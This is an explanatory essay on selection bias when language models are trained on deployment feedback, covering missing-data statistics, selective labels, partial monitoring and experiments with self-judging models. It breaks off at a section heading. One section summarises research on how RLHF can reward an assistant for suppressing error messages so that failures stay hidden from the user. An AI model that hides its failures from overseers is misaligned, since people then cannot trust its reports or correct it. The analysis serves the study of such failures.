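# Selection bias in learning from deployment: failures that go unnoticed or are blamed on something else

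## How deployed models learn from use, and where failures drop out

Selection bias is error that arises when the cases someone observes differ systematically from the full set of cases. A telephone survey about telephone ownership is an extreme example, because it reaches only people who have telephones. Selection bias can also affect the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers increasingly train new versions on records of how people used the old ones. Developers can use a failure to correct the model only if it leaves a usable record, and some kinds of failure do so much more often than others. Users tend to complain when code crashes in front of them, but they tend to give thanks for code that works today, even if it will make every change harder next year.

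Outsiders cannot tell how much of the training of well-known models works this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to the rewards for one update. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop at the code-editor company Cursor that uses data on user behaviour to produce a new version of a coding model in about five hours. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies are betting on simulated tasks with checkable answers and throwing away the more valuable data from real use. These accounts are compatible, since a company can train on ratings and still discard most of the data about what happens to its model's work afterwards.

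### From a reaction to new weights

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The news outlet Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn*, describes learning as a model updating these numbers, and notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't update them. For the exchange to change the weights, somebody has to record it, convert the record into training data, and train the model on it. This cycle from use to record to training to the next version is a production feedback loop.

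A coding assistant can learn from how people use its code. When a user asks for a function, the model writes one, and the software around the model records whether the user keeps the code, deletes it, types a complaint or says nothing. A fixed rule or a second model then converts this record into either a reward, a number for how good the output was, or an example for the model to imitate. A training run uses the result to adjust the model's weights, and the developer deploys the new version.

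The training changes the model's policy, which assigns a probability to every possible output in each situation. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards outputs with high rewards. In OpenAI's description of its own version, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. A training signal is any information about an output that changes the weights in training. The true reward (how good the output really was) can differ from the observed reward (the score the training system gave it). If a wrong answer gets a good score, the update makes that answer more likely.

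Explicit feedback is what users give on purpose, such as a rating or a complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers whether the user is satisfied, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a request, or leaving. Some papers use the terms differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls heart emojis implicit, although users press them deliberately, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts typed corrections as implicit.

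Turning a user's reaction into a reward can be very simple. For RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, engineers modified a code-completion plugin to record whether the user accepts each suggestion, and used that as the reward. Pressing Tab counts as accepting, while ten seconds without Tab, or any other edit, counts as rejecting. At Meta, Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict the reaction. They labelled each chatbot response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, trained the model on those labels, and used its predictions as one of several rewards.

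*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of reactions to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a terminal. After each action, a scoring model receives whatever came next, such as a user's reply, a test result or an error message. It scores the action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward.

Loops of this kind are older than current chatbots. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a small-talk bot that estimated from its partner's messages how satisfied the partner was. If the estimate was above a threshold, the bot saved the partner's reply as a new example to imitate; otherwise it asked "What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer. The bot was tested on picking the right reply from 20 candidates. Retraining on both kinds of record raised its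 accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% when it had started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it had started with 131,000. The partners were crowdworkers hired to chat, so they were probably more willing to answer the question than customers would be.

In the same experiments, the team also added the bot's own replies as training examples, keeping only those with a favourable satisfaction estimate. Accuracy in the smaller setting fell from 30.3% to 22.7%, so this filter had not made the replies safe to imitate.

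### Five steps between a failure and the training data

A failure first has to appear while the developer is still collecting feedback on the output. That period can be ten seconds, as in the plugin above. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, it lasts until the next message or tool result, so a program that passes a test earns a good score even if it breaks on other data the following week. For long tasks, they add a reward for the final outcome, which extends the period only to the end of the task. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public account of a faulty update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

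Then a person or a monitor has to recognise the failure as one. A silent failure produces no error, complaint or alarm when it happens. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that serve language models, distinguishes failures by whether standard monitoring detects them. A loud failure crashes, times out or returns an error code, while a silent one returns a success code and passes every health check but gives a wrong result. Engineers fix loud failures because they trigger alerts. Silent failures are therefore scarce in bug trackers and incident reports, however common they are. The catalogue contains only two silent entries, so this argument explains how such failures go unrecorded but doesn't measure how many do. That number is hard to measure in any case. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one production agent system, includes only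 failures that had been noticed by the time the study ended, a limitation stated in the paper.

Users also miss failures. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) caution in *Reading Between the Lines* that a programmer may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. Such a failure is unnoticed until a person or monitor recognises it.

Knowing that something went wrong is not enough to tell which act caused it. Training has to assign the bad score to a particular output, and a common rule is to pick the nearest one. Nam and colleagues judge each of the assistant's turns by the tone of the user message that directly follows, and Wang's team likewise scores an action by what comes straight after it. This works when the user spots a wrong answer at once. But if a mistake in the assistant's second turn surfaces after its ninth, the ninth gets the bad score. This is a misattributed failure,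 one that someone noticed but blamed on something other than the act that caused it. People can also wrongly blame something outside the conversation, such as the hardware, a colleague's code or the user's own instructions.

The user's knowledge of a failure must also reach the developer, and few users press the rating buttons. In logs of about 36,000 turns between programmers at Google and their coding assistant, Nam and colleagues found thumbs ratings on 0.6%, which they attributed to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. They found a signal in the tone of ordinary messages in about 8%. Implicit feedback can recover some failures that nobody set out to report, but only if the user comes back to the conversation and writes something. Even then, the message may contain little to learn from. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of the barriers to giving feedback, cites earlier work in which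 only a minority of turns carried an explicit correction. An engineer who sees the fault, fixes it by hand and moves on leaves an unreported failure, meaning one that someone noticed but that the developer has no usable record of.

The last step is choosing which exchanges to train on. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a "judge" decides each night which of the day's attempts a small model will train on. One of the study's judges drops every reaction it cannot clearly classify as positive or negative, such as silence, "hmm" or a user settling for what is available. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) splits a user's message into separate points and marks some of them as not warranting an update. Wang's team excludes whole classes of exchange, including auxiliary queries and the agent's maintenance of its own memory. There are good reasons to filter. For example,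 Liu and colleagues found users in public chat logs who praised a model for complying with harmful requests. But a filter strict enough to remove noise will also remove faint evidence of real failures.

The order can vary. A user may complain first and leave the developer to find the cause, and an automatic test can detect, trace and report a failure in a single step.

### An invented example: 1,000 failures

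Suppose a coding model produces 1,000 failures in a month. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the failures that remain after the previous step.

| Step | Share that passes | Failures left | Failures lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows itself in the collection period | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Someone notices it | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| Someone traces it to the model's act | 50% | 150 | 150 |
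| A report reaches the developer | 20% | 30 | 120 |
| The developer admits it to training | 50% | 15 | 15 |

Of the 1,000 failures, 15 (1.5%) reach the training data as failures. Doubling the reporting rate would raise that number to 30. If every failure that had appeared were noticed, traced, reported and admitted to the training data, the number would rise only to 500, because the other 500 had not yet appeared when collection closed.

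Losing failures along the way biases the data when some kinds are lost more often than others. If the 15 that reach training resembled the original 1,000, a company with millions of users would only have to wait longer for enough examples. But suppose that 500 of the failures are crashes and 500 are design faults, and that 80% of the crashes show in time but only 20% of the design faults do. The overall rate is still 50%. If the later steps affect both kinds equally, 12 crashes and 3 design faults reach training. The data then contain four crashes for every design fault, although the two are equally common, and collecting more data in the same way will reproduce that ratio. Statisticians call outcomes "missing not at random" when the chance of recording an outcome depends on the outcome itself.

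### What happens to the other 985

Many of the lost failures are still in the developer's logs as model outputs. How they affect the model depends largely on what the training system does with them.

A system that learns from use may discard unclear reactions, as Kongsilp's strict judge does. The weights are then not updated on the outputs that drew those reactions, and the model misses what it could have learned from them.

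Training on deployment data may count unnoticed failures as successes, which is worse than leaving them out. If a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion with a hidden bug, the plugin's reward counts the suggestion as good. The training signal then rewards the failure, so it is wrong to describe such failures as giving "no training signal", as people sometimes do.

When someone blames a failure on the wrong cause, the faulty action goes unpenalized and a sound one may be penalized instead. If someone records a failure too late, training has already used the output with the score it had when data collection closed. The developer can still use the late report to correct a later version of the model, but only if they have kept a link between the outcome and the original output.

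What a system learns from deployment depends partly on how it handles silence from users. Kongsilp's judge does not use silence as a signal, while RLinf's plugin counts ten seconds of it as a rejection. Han and colleagues gave every response without a heart the label 0. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so an excellent answer and an undetected failure nearly always got the same label.

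### A module boundary, a slow query and a payment field

Three invented cases from programming show different ways that failures can drop out. In one, a programmer asks the model to add discounts to an online shop. The model puts the discount rules in the module (self-contained part of the program) that handles orders, instead of giving them their own module. The tests pass and the programmer keeps the code. A year later the shop's owners want discounts on subscriptions too, and a change that should have taken a day takes two weeks because so much other code now depends on the old layout. This is architectural debt, a design choice that works at first but makes later changes slower or riskier. It usually drops out at the start, because nothing has gone wrong by the time collection ends, and a loop that rewards kept code will have scored it as a success.

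In another case, the model writes a database query that reads an entire table to find a few records. The query returns instantly on the test database's 1,000 rows, but on 10 million rows it exceeds the time limit and the page fails. This is a scale-dependent failure, meaning one that appears only above some amount of data, traffic or machines. Usually the table grows slowly and the fault appears too late, as with the module boundary. If the table is large from the first day, somebody notices within hours, but the alarm goes to the operations team, who never saw the conversation with the model. They may well blame the traffic and rent a bigger machine, in which case the failure drops out at tracing.

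In the payment case, the model writes a correct program that reads the sum a customer paid from the "amount" field in an outside payment service's replies. Some months later, the service redefines the field as the sum left after its own fee. This is an API change, a change in the interface or behaviour of an outside service on which a program relies, and it may cause no visible error. Every request still succeeds, but the shop's books understate its sales by a few per cent. The failure usually drops out because nobody notices it. If an accountant does find the gap, tracing it is difficult for a different reason than in the query case. The code was correct when the model wrote it, so blaming the payment service is at least partly fair. The model could still have pinned the program to a fixed version of the interface or added a check that the totals agree, but a record that reads "provider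 changed the field" mentions neither precaution.

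## What theory says about learning from incomplete outcomes

Statisticians studied missing outcomes long before chatbots existed, and much of their theory applies to feedback loops in deployed systems. The first problem is estimating how good a deployed model is when most of its outputs are never judged.

Let Y be 1 if an output was good and 0 if it was bad, and let R be 1 if that outcome reached the data and 0 if it didn't. Let X be everything the developer can see about a request even if nobody rated the answer, such as its topic and length. The observation probability is the chance that R = 1. Outcomes are missing at random if, among requests with the same X, this probability is the same for good and bad outputs. For example, users might rate cooking advice twice as often as legal advice, but a developer who knows the topics can correct for the difference if users rate good and bad advice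 equally often within each topic. Outcomes are missing not at random if the observation probability still depends on Y among requests with the same X.

### Why rated answers mislead

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 80% of them good, and users rate 1% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. The developer receives 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, so only 44% of the rated answers are good. If users instead rate 5% of the good answers and 1% of the bad ones, the developer receives 400 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so 95% of the rated answers are good, even though the model is no better.

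A short formula gives the size of the gap:

average over rated cases − average over all cases = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1)

The covariance, Cov(Y, R), is positive if good outputs are more likely to leave a record and negative if bad ones are. The number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more answers reduces only the random error.

Complaints can make a system look worse than it is, even when some faults go unreported. If users report most crashes but hardly any design faults, the overall rating may be too low while the rating of the model's design work is too high.

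### Selective labels

A judge who decides on bail is predicting whether a defendant will return to court without committing another offence. The court finds out only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome (the "label") that the decision was about. The same problem occurs in lending and hiring.

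A program trained on released defendants learns about a different group from the one it will judge. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the program as estimating the chance of an outcome given the defendant's features and the judge's decision to release, whereas the court wants the chance given the features alone. More cases don't fix this, because the program's measured error rate settles at its error rate among released defendants, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows can differ from its error rate among all defendants. Judges may also react to things that aren't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If these also predict reoffending, the outcomes are missing not at random.

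The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth made the same point about human judgement in 1978. An employer sees how the people she hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. If 80% of applicants would have succeeded, she can hire at random and still expect an 80% success rate, which she may credit to her skill at judging applicants. Einhorn and Hogarth added that acting on a judgement can help make it come true, for instance if new employees get training and support that the rejected applicants never had. They used these mechanisms to explain why people stay confident in judgements that have little validity.

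A similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive. The same bias can inflate estimates of how many of a model's failures a monitor catches. If a monitor flags 200 of 1,000 failures, engineers who check every flagged output but only 5% of the rest will find about 40 of the 800 failures it missed. They may conclude that the monitor catches 200 of 240 failures, or 83%, when it catches 20%.

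Bail records have an advantage over records from a feedback loop because the court knows which defendants it detained, and therefore which outcomes are missing. A coding assistant's log may show only that the user kept the code, so a developer can't tell whether the code is good or has a fault that no one has noticed yet.

### Weighting by the observation probability

The standard correction is inverse probability weighting. If a case had a one-in-five chance of entering the records, it counts for five cases. For N outputs, where pᵢ is the observation probability of output i, the estimate of the true average is

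(1/N) × Σ RᵢYᵢ / pᵢ

Outputs without a record contribute nothing, because their Rᵢ is 0. The estimate is right on average because an output with probability pᵢ of being recorded enters the sum a fraction pᵢ of the time and counts 1/pᵢ times when it does.

Suppose 90% of 1,000 short scripts work and 50% of 1,000 database migrations work. Outcomes come back for 20% of the scripts and 5% of the migrations, regardless of whether they worked. The records then hold 200 scripts with 180 successes and 50 migrations with 25 successes, so the plain success rate is 205 out of 250, or 82%. Weighting each success by the inverse of its reporting rate turns the 180 into 900 and the 25 into 500. This gives an estimate of 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70%, which is the true rate.

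The method needs every kind of case to have some chance of entering the records. De-Arteaga's team point out that this is often false in bail decisions. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If none of them are ever released, p is zero and there are no records to weight more heavily. If users never reported on migrations in the example above, the scripts would still supply 900 successes, but the other 1,000 outputs could all be good or all bad. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 45% to 95%, and only outside knowledge could narrow the range. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. A report with a one-in-10,000 chance of arriving counts as 10,000 outputs, so the estimate jumps whenever one comes in.

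Failures that appear only after data collection has ended have zero probability of being observed. If a plugin collects reactions for ten seconds, no reweighting of those reactions will show how hard the code is to maintain a year later.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling such gaps using agreement among experts. If call workers at a child-welfare hotline would almost never investigate a certain kind of call, the method labels those calls harmless and adds them to the training data. This made little difference on the hotline's real records because few calls were so clear-cut. The researchers also altered the records so that workers correctly dismissed many more calls. On these records, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and the added labels helped. The method works if experts are right when they agree. Applied to deployed code, it would treat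 the absence of any complaints as approval.

Chen and colleagues rely on disagreement between judges instead. If courts assign cases at random, the defendants a strict judge detains resemble some of those a lenient judge releases, so the lenient judge's records provide information about the detained defendants. Even then, Chen and colleagues can recover the exact error rate only under an assumption they consider too strong. Without it, they calculate upper and lower bounds. A software company could imitate this method by randomly assigning outputs to reviewers who differ in thoroughness. This would help with faults that a careful reviewer can see, but not with those that nobody could see yet.

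### Estimating quality from thumbs up and thumbs down

Ordinary weighting has another weakness. The weights in the scripts example depended only on the type of request. If dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones within each type, the developer needs separate response rates for the two groups within each type, and can't get those rates from the records.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, work through this case for language models. Let q be the share of good answers in a topic, r₊ the chance that a user responds to a good answer and r₋ the chance that a user responds to a bad one. Two numbers are available from the records:

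share of answers with a thumbs up = q × r₊

share of answers with a thumbs down = (1 − q) × r₋

These are two equations with three unknowns. Suppose 1% of answers get a thumbs up and 1% get a thumbs down. The model's answers might be good 90% of the time, with users responding to 1.1% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Or they might be good 20% of the time, with users responding to 5% of good answers and 1.25% of bad ones. Both possibilities fit the observed rates perfectly, as does every value of q in between.

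The paper's remedy is to add rough knowledge about how people use rating buttons. The method groups requests into topics by text similarity, estimates quality and response rates for each topic, and averages across topics, weighted by their share of traffic. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, which describes what values are plausible before the data come in. In the successful version, the prior for response rates is centred on users responding to about 7% of good answers and 2.5 times as often to bad ones, while the prior for quality is vague.

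To test this, the researchers needed answers whose true quality they knew, so they took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers per prompt. They counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, which made 62.5% of the answers good. They then hid the scores and simulated users who respond to only some of the answers and are more likely to respond when dissatisfied. How much more likely varied by topic, from no difference up to a limit that the researchers raised in steps. The method dropped about half the answers because they belonged to no clear topic.

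| Upper limit on how many times likelier dissatisfied users were to respond | Error of the plain average (points) | Error with weighting by topic (points) | Error with the informed prior (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points across this range, but the detailed results show errors from 2.5 to 43. Both give the informed version's error as 4 to 13 points. At a limit of 10, the plain average put the system at 26% good, while the informed version put it at 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. Four other Bayesian versions, without the informed prior, were off by 22 to 33 points, and one of them was too high, at 85%. The informed version's estimate is imprecise, but its range contained the true value in all 50 repetitions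 with fresh simulated users.

The informed version did worst of the three methods in the table when satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, because its prior assumes different response rates. The prior therefore has to be roughly right for the product. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that an operator can estimate it from a dashboard by assuming that about half the answers are good, since any true quality between 30% and 70% would give similar results. But they cite a deployed system outside that range, whose ratings were 34% positive and whose true quality, after correction, was 83%. If its thumbs down outnumbered its thumbs up by two to one, the half-good assumption would imply that dissatisfied users were twice as likely to respond as satisfied ones, when they were almost ten times as likely.

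More importantly for silent failures, every simulated user who responded gave the correct verdict, so none gave a thumbs up to a subtly wrong answer. The experiment covers users who know whether an answer is right but don't report it, and the method can't correct for users who don't know.

### Training can favour the method whose failures stay hidden

An error in estimation misleads the people who read the dashboard. In training, the same error changes the model.

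Suppose a coding model can do one kind of task in two ways. Method A fails 20% of the time, and someone always catches the failure. Method B fails 30% of the time, and someone catches one failure in ten. Each success scores +1 and each failure −1. Over 100 tasks, A has 80 successes and 20 failures, for a true average of 0.60. B has 70 successes and 30 failures, for a true average of 0.40, so the developer should want the model to use A.

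But the developer learns of only 3 of B's 30 failures. If the developer discards the other 27, B's scores add up to 67, which averages 0.67 over all 100 tasks or 0.92 over the 73 with a recorded outcome. If the developer counts the 27 as successes, B's average is 0.94. All three averages are higher than A's 0.60.

A modest improvement in detection wouldn't reverse B's lead. If uncaught failures count as successes, B stays ahead until someone catches two-thirds of its failures. If uncaught failures are discarded and the total is divided by all 100 tasks, the threshold is one-third. Training that moved the model from A to B would look like progress because known failures would fall from 20 per 100 tasks to 3, even though actual failures would rise from 20 to 30.

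Retraining on each new model's data may not correct the error and can make it worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on the cases its predecessor accepted can end up as far as possible from the model that full data would produce. In their example, all the loan applicants would repay. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it improves the scores of a tenth of the applicants and lowers the rest. A model trained on full data would use the lowest setting, which gives everyone the same score. But at any higher setting, the lender accepts only the favoured tenth and sees all of them repay, so retraining raises the number to its maximum. This deliberately crude example rules out a general guarantee that retraining will find the right model, but it doesn't show how far real systems drift.

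*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) reports an earlier finding that a lender with a fixed cutoff may never discover a better policy, whereas one that sometimes accepts applicants at random can. Learning this way can reduce early rewards, and Wei shows that a decision-maker who values early rewards more than later ones may do best to stop accepting applicants, and therefore stop learning, while still uncertain. A decision-maker who cares only about the average reward over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of accepting.

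### A discarded sample is not neutral

Leaving doubtful cases out of policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, removes their effect on training only in special circumstances, though a developer may believe it always does.

In policy-gradient training, each output pushes the weights by an amount proportional to

(reward − baseline) × the direction that makes this output more likely

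The baseline is a reference score, often the average reward of recent outputs or of several attempts at the same task. Training makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every output has a score, the choice of baseline doesn't affect whether method A or method B gains on average, because the baseline lowers the average push toward each by the same amount.

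Neither a discarded output nor an output whose reward equals the baseline pushes the weights, so discarding a failure has the same effect as giving it the baseline as its reward. With baseline b, A's average push is 0.60 − b. B's is 0.67 − 0.73b, since only 73 of its 100 outputs count. B's push exceeds A's by 0.07 + 0.27b, which is positive unless b is below about −0.26. The table shows the effect on B's average; A's stays at 0.60.

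| What happens to B's 27 uncaught failures | Reward each one gets in effect | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Scored correctly | −1 | 0.40 |
| Scored as zero | 0 | 0.67 |
| Discarded, with a baseline of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Counted as successes | 1 | 0.94 |

So the figure of 0.67 for discarding holds in policy-gradient training only if the baseline is zero. If the baseline is the average of all recorded scores, and the model uses A and B equally often, the figure is 0.73 and B's average is 0.87. With this baseline, higher recorded scores give each discarded failure more credit.

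Discarding an output is harmless if its true reward equals the baseline. Discarding is also harmless on average if it removes outputs at random, at the same rate for each method, because it then only slows training. Filters that drop unclear cases rarely meet either condition. Cursor found a flaw of this kind in its own training loop, which had been discarding invalid tool calls.

Recording a hidden reward as zero isn't neutral when the baseline isn't zero. Research on "monitored" decision problems, in which a learner can't always see its rewards, therefore uses a separate symbol for a reward that exists but is hidden. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves the room. The learner stops receiving rewards, but the task and the scores the supervisor would have given stay the same. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes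 this from the problem of sparse rewards, where the learner sees every reward but most are zero. When rewards are hidden, the learner may first have to do something unrewarding, such as pressing a button that turns the monitor on. These methods require the learner to know when a reward is hidden, and a feedback loop that records missing feedback as success or failure loses that information.

### When people judge only what they can see

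The detection rates for A and B were fixed by assumption. In practice, training can change these rates, because a model's behaviour can affect what people see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and the system infers from their choices how good each output is.

In their leading example, an AI assistant installs two pieces of graphics software on a user's computer, and the user sees only a log of the results. If the second installation fails, an error normally appears in the log, but the assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of it. The log then doesn't mention the second program, and the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

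Some invented values illustrate how training goes wrong. Skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −1.2, because it is harder to repair. If a user who sees a log with no error thinks there is a 25% chance that it hides a failure, the user's estimate is 0.25 × −1.2, or −0.3. This is higher than −1, so hiding the error looks better than showing it, although it is worse. With these values, the user would prefer the visible error only if they were more than 83% sure that the log hid a failure. Lang and colleagues calculated such a threshold for their own version of the example, and in their simulations the learned behaviour switched exactly where they had predicted.

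In the general theory, the return is the total reward over everything that happens in a task. Suppose people see everything and choose between two sequences with a probability that depends on the difference in return. Unlimited comparisons are then enough to determine the return up to a constant, and so to find the best policy. If people see only part of what happens, they judge by the return they expect, given their beliefs about the rest. Standard RLHF treats their choices as if they had seen everything, so it learns this "return as the human sees it".

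The difference between the two returns can go either way. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which the human's estimate exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. In the example above, the hidden failure has an overestimation error of 0.9. Averaged over everything a policy does,

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

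The paper's main result, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy that maximizes apparent return with one that maximizes true return, when neither policy does both. The first policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so by the equation above it must have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first possibility deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. An assistant overjustifies if it fills the log with details the user doesn't want, just to prove that an installation succeeded. The definition of deceptive inflation depends only on these averages, so a model can meet it without intending to deceive.

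A model that moves from method A to method B fits the definition of deceptive inflation, even though nothing in the example hides an error on purpose. If the developer counts uncaught failures as successes, each one has an overestimation error of 2, because it scores +1 when it should score −1. B has 27 uncaught failures in 100 tasks, so its average overestimation error is 0.54, which is the difference between its true average score of 0.40 and its apparent score of 0.94.

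The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the comparison data are unlimited, that people choose in the statistically regular way described above, and that they don't know which policy produced what they see. If they knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, the apparent and true returns would be equal. The theorem describes what goes wrong if the apparently best policy isn't truly best, but it doesn't establish how often that happens or how much harm it does.

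A natural remedy is to model what people can and can't see, and to interpret their choices accordingly. Lang and colleagues show that this helps but can leave an ambiguity. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the user's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. The data would fit an extremely high value for success with suppressed errors if a low value for ordinary success balanced it, and a system that adopted those values would suppress errors. Theorem 5.2 shows that, in general, even a system with unlimited data and exact knowledge of people's beliefs can't distinguish between two return functions that differ only in ways that average out under those beliefs. Sometimes no such differences exist, as in the paper's example of the overfull log, and the choices then determine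 the return.

In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the user's limited view found it in three. Ambiguity remained in one of those three, and the researchers attributed its success there to luck. The simulations also gave the system the user's exact beliefs, which no company has for its customers.

### Games in which no strategy can learn

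All these methods leave something undetermined when the data lack the necessary information. The theory of partial monitoring describes which problems have this limitation. It studies repeated games in which, each round, a learner chooses an action, the world produces an outcome, and the learner incurs a loss. The learner sees only a feedback signal, which may or may not reveal the loss. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss from using the best single action every round.

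*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) sorted nearly all such games with two possible outcomes into four classes by how fast regret must grow in the worst case. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) extended the classification to games with any finite number of outcomes, except for some cases that *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) later settled.

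In trivial games one action is always best and regret is zero. In easy games regret grows roughly with the square root of T. An example is an orchard that can either sell an apple untasted or taste it, which reveals whether it was rotten but uses it up. In hard games regret grows with T to the power 2/3, as for a spam filter that must interrupt the user to get the right answer. In both easy and hard games, the loss per round shrinks towards that of the best action. In hopeless games regret grows in proportion to T, so the learner may go on making the same mistakes at the same rate forever. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), this happens because at least two actions could each be the best one, and the learner can't get any feedback that distinguishes between them.

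The proof for a simple case is short. Suppose a coding model must repeatedly choose between giving a feature its own module and adding it to an existing one. In one world, every feature will later need changes, so a separate module is always right. In the other, none will, so a separate module is wasted effort. Each wrong choice adds 1 to the learner's loss. By the time data collection ends, the tests have passed in both worlds, so the learner receives the same feedback and must behave the same way in both. If it chooses separate modules in n of T rounds, its loss is T − n in the first world and n in the second. Whatever the strategy, at least one of these losses is T/2 or more.

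The result concerns the worst case and what a learner can get from feedback alone. A model that has learned good engineering practice from books and existing code may choose well in the conditions it actually faces, but deployment feedback would have contributed nothing to that. Collecting feedback for longer can also turn the problem into a different, easier game.

A hopeless game also becomes merely hard if the developer can ask an expert, at a cost of 1, which choice was right in a given round. The game then has exactly the same structure as the spam filter's, and its regret grows as T to the power 2/3. Over a million rounds that is about 10,000, ignoring constant factors, while the regret in the hopeless version is at least 500,000 in one of the two worlds. The gap widens as T grows, which is the theoretical case for auditing some outputs at random even if nobody has complained about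 them.

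## Experiments in which the true outcome is known

The theory of partial monitoring describes the worst that can happen to a learner whose feedback doesn't reveal its failures, while experiments can show what happens to language models in practice. The experimenter picks tasks whose results a program can check and records the true result of every attempt, but trains the model on something else, such as a user's reaction or the score of an evaluator who saw only part of what happened. The experimenter can then count the hidden failures, which are the attempts that failed but earned a good score. Training a second copy of the model on the true results shows how well the same training works when no failures are hidden.

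### Five judges in a simulated shop

In the longest experiment of this kind, Kongsilp ran small Qwen3 models through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. Most of these lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model reads a request, searches, clicks and buys. An attempt ends with a purchase or after 15 steps, and a program scores how well the product matches the request.

Each day, a model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, a judge selected some of the attempts, and a training run taught the model to imitate them. Each morning, the model took an exam, scored from 0 to 100, on 50 tasks it never trained on. The first comparison used the judges below, with five lives for each.

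| Judge | What made an attempt a lesson | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The shop's own score was at least half marks | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user reacted with clear approval, which the judge read without error | 42 |
| Self | The model reviewed its own attempt and approved | 27 |
| Self with feedback | The same, but the model also read the user's words | 23 |
| None | The model never trained | 14 |

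With the oracle, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. The self-judging models averaged 55 by day 7, and those that also read the user's words averaged 45, but the scores of all these lives fell over the following week. Kongsilp then ran five lives with the "self with feedback" judge for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14, and finished the year at an average of 5, with three of the five at zero. A single life with the oracle still scored 61 on day 365.

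The self-judges approved many bad attempts even though their prompt listed what the model had bought, or stated that it had bought nothing. Between 17% and 47% of the lessons in these lives were failures.

Other experiments have found the same rise and fall when a model supplies its own reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes training that rewards a model when its answer matches the majority of its answers to the same question. At first this worked as well as training on correct answers. Later, in every setting tested, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. *M-GRPO* (2025) also reports early gains followed by collapse. The collapse can be avoided, at least in mathematics. The method in *Co-rewarding* (2025) does not let the current model alone determine its reward, and in several settings it matched or beat training on correct answers.

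A collapse also doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a coding model with 7 billion weights learned from a pass/fail grader. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps but was close to zero by step 200. In the shop, a cause other than the judge is less likely, because the oracle lives went through similar nightly training without collapsing.

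### Polite thanks read as success

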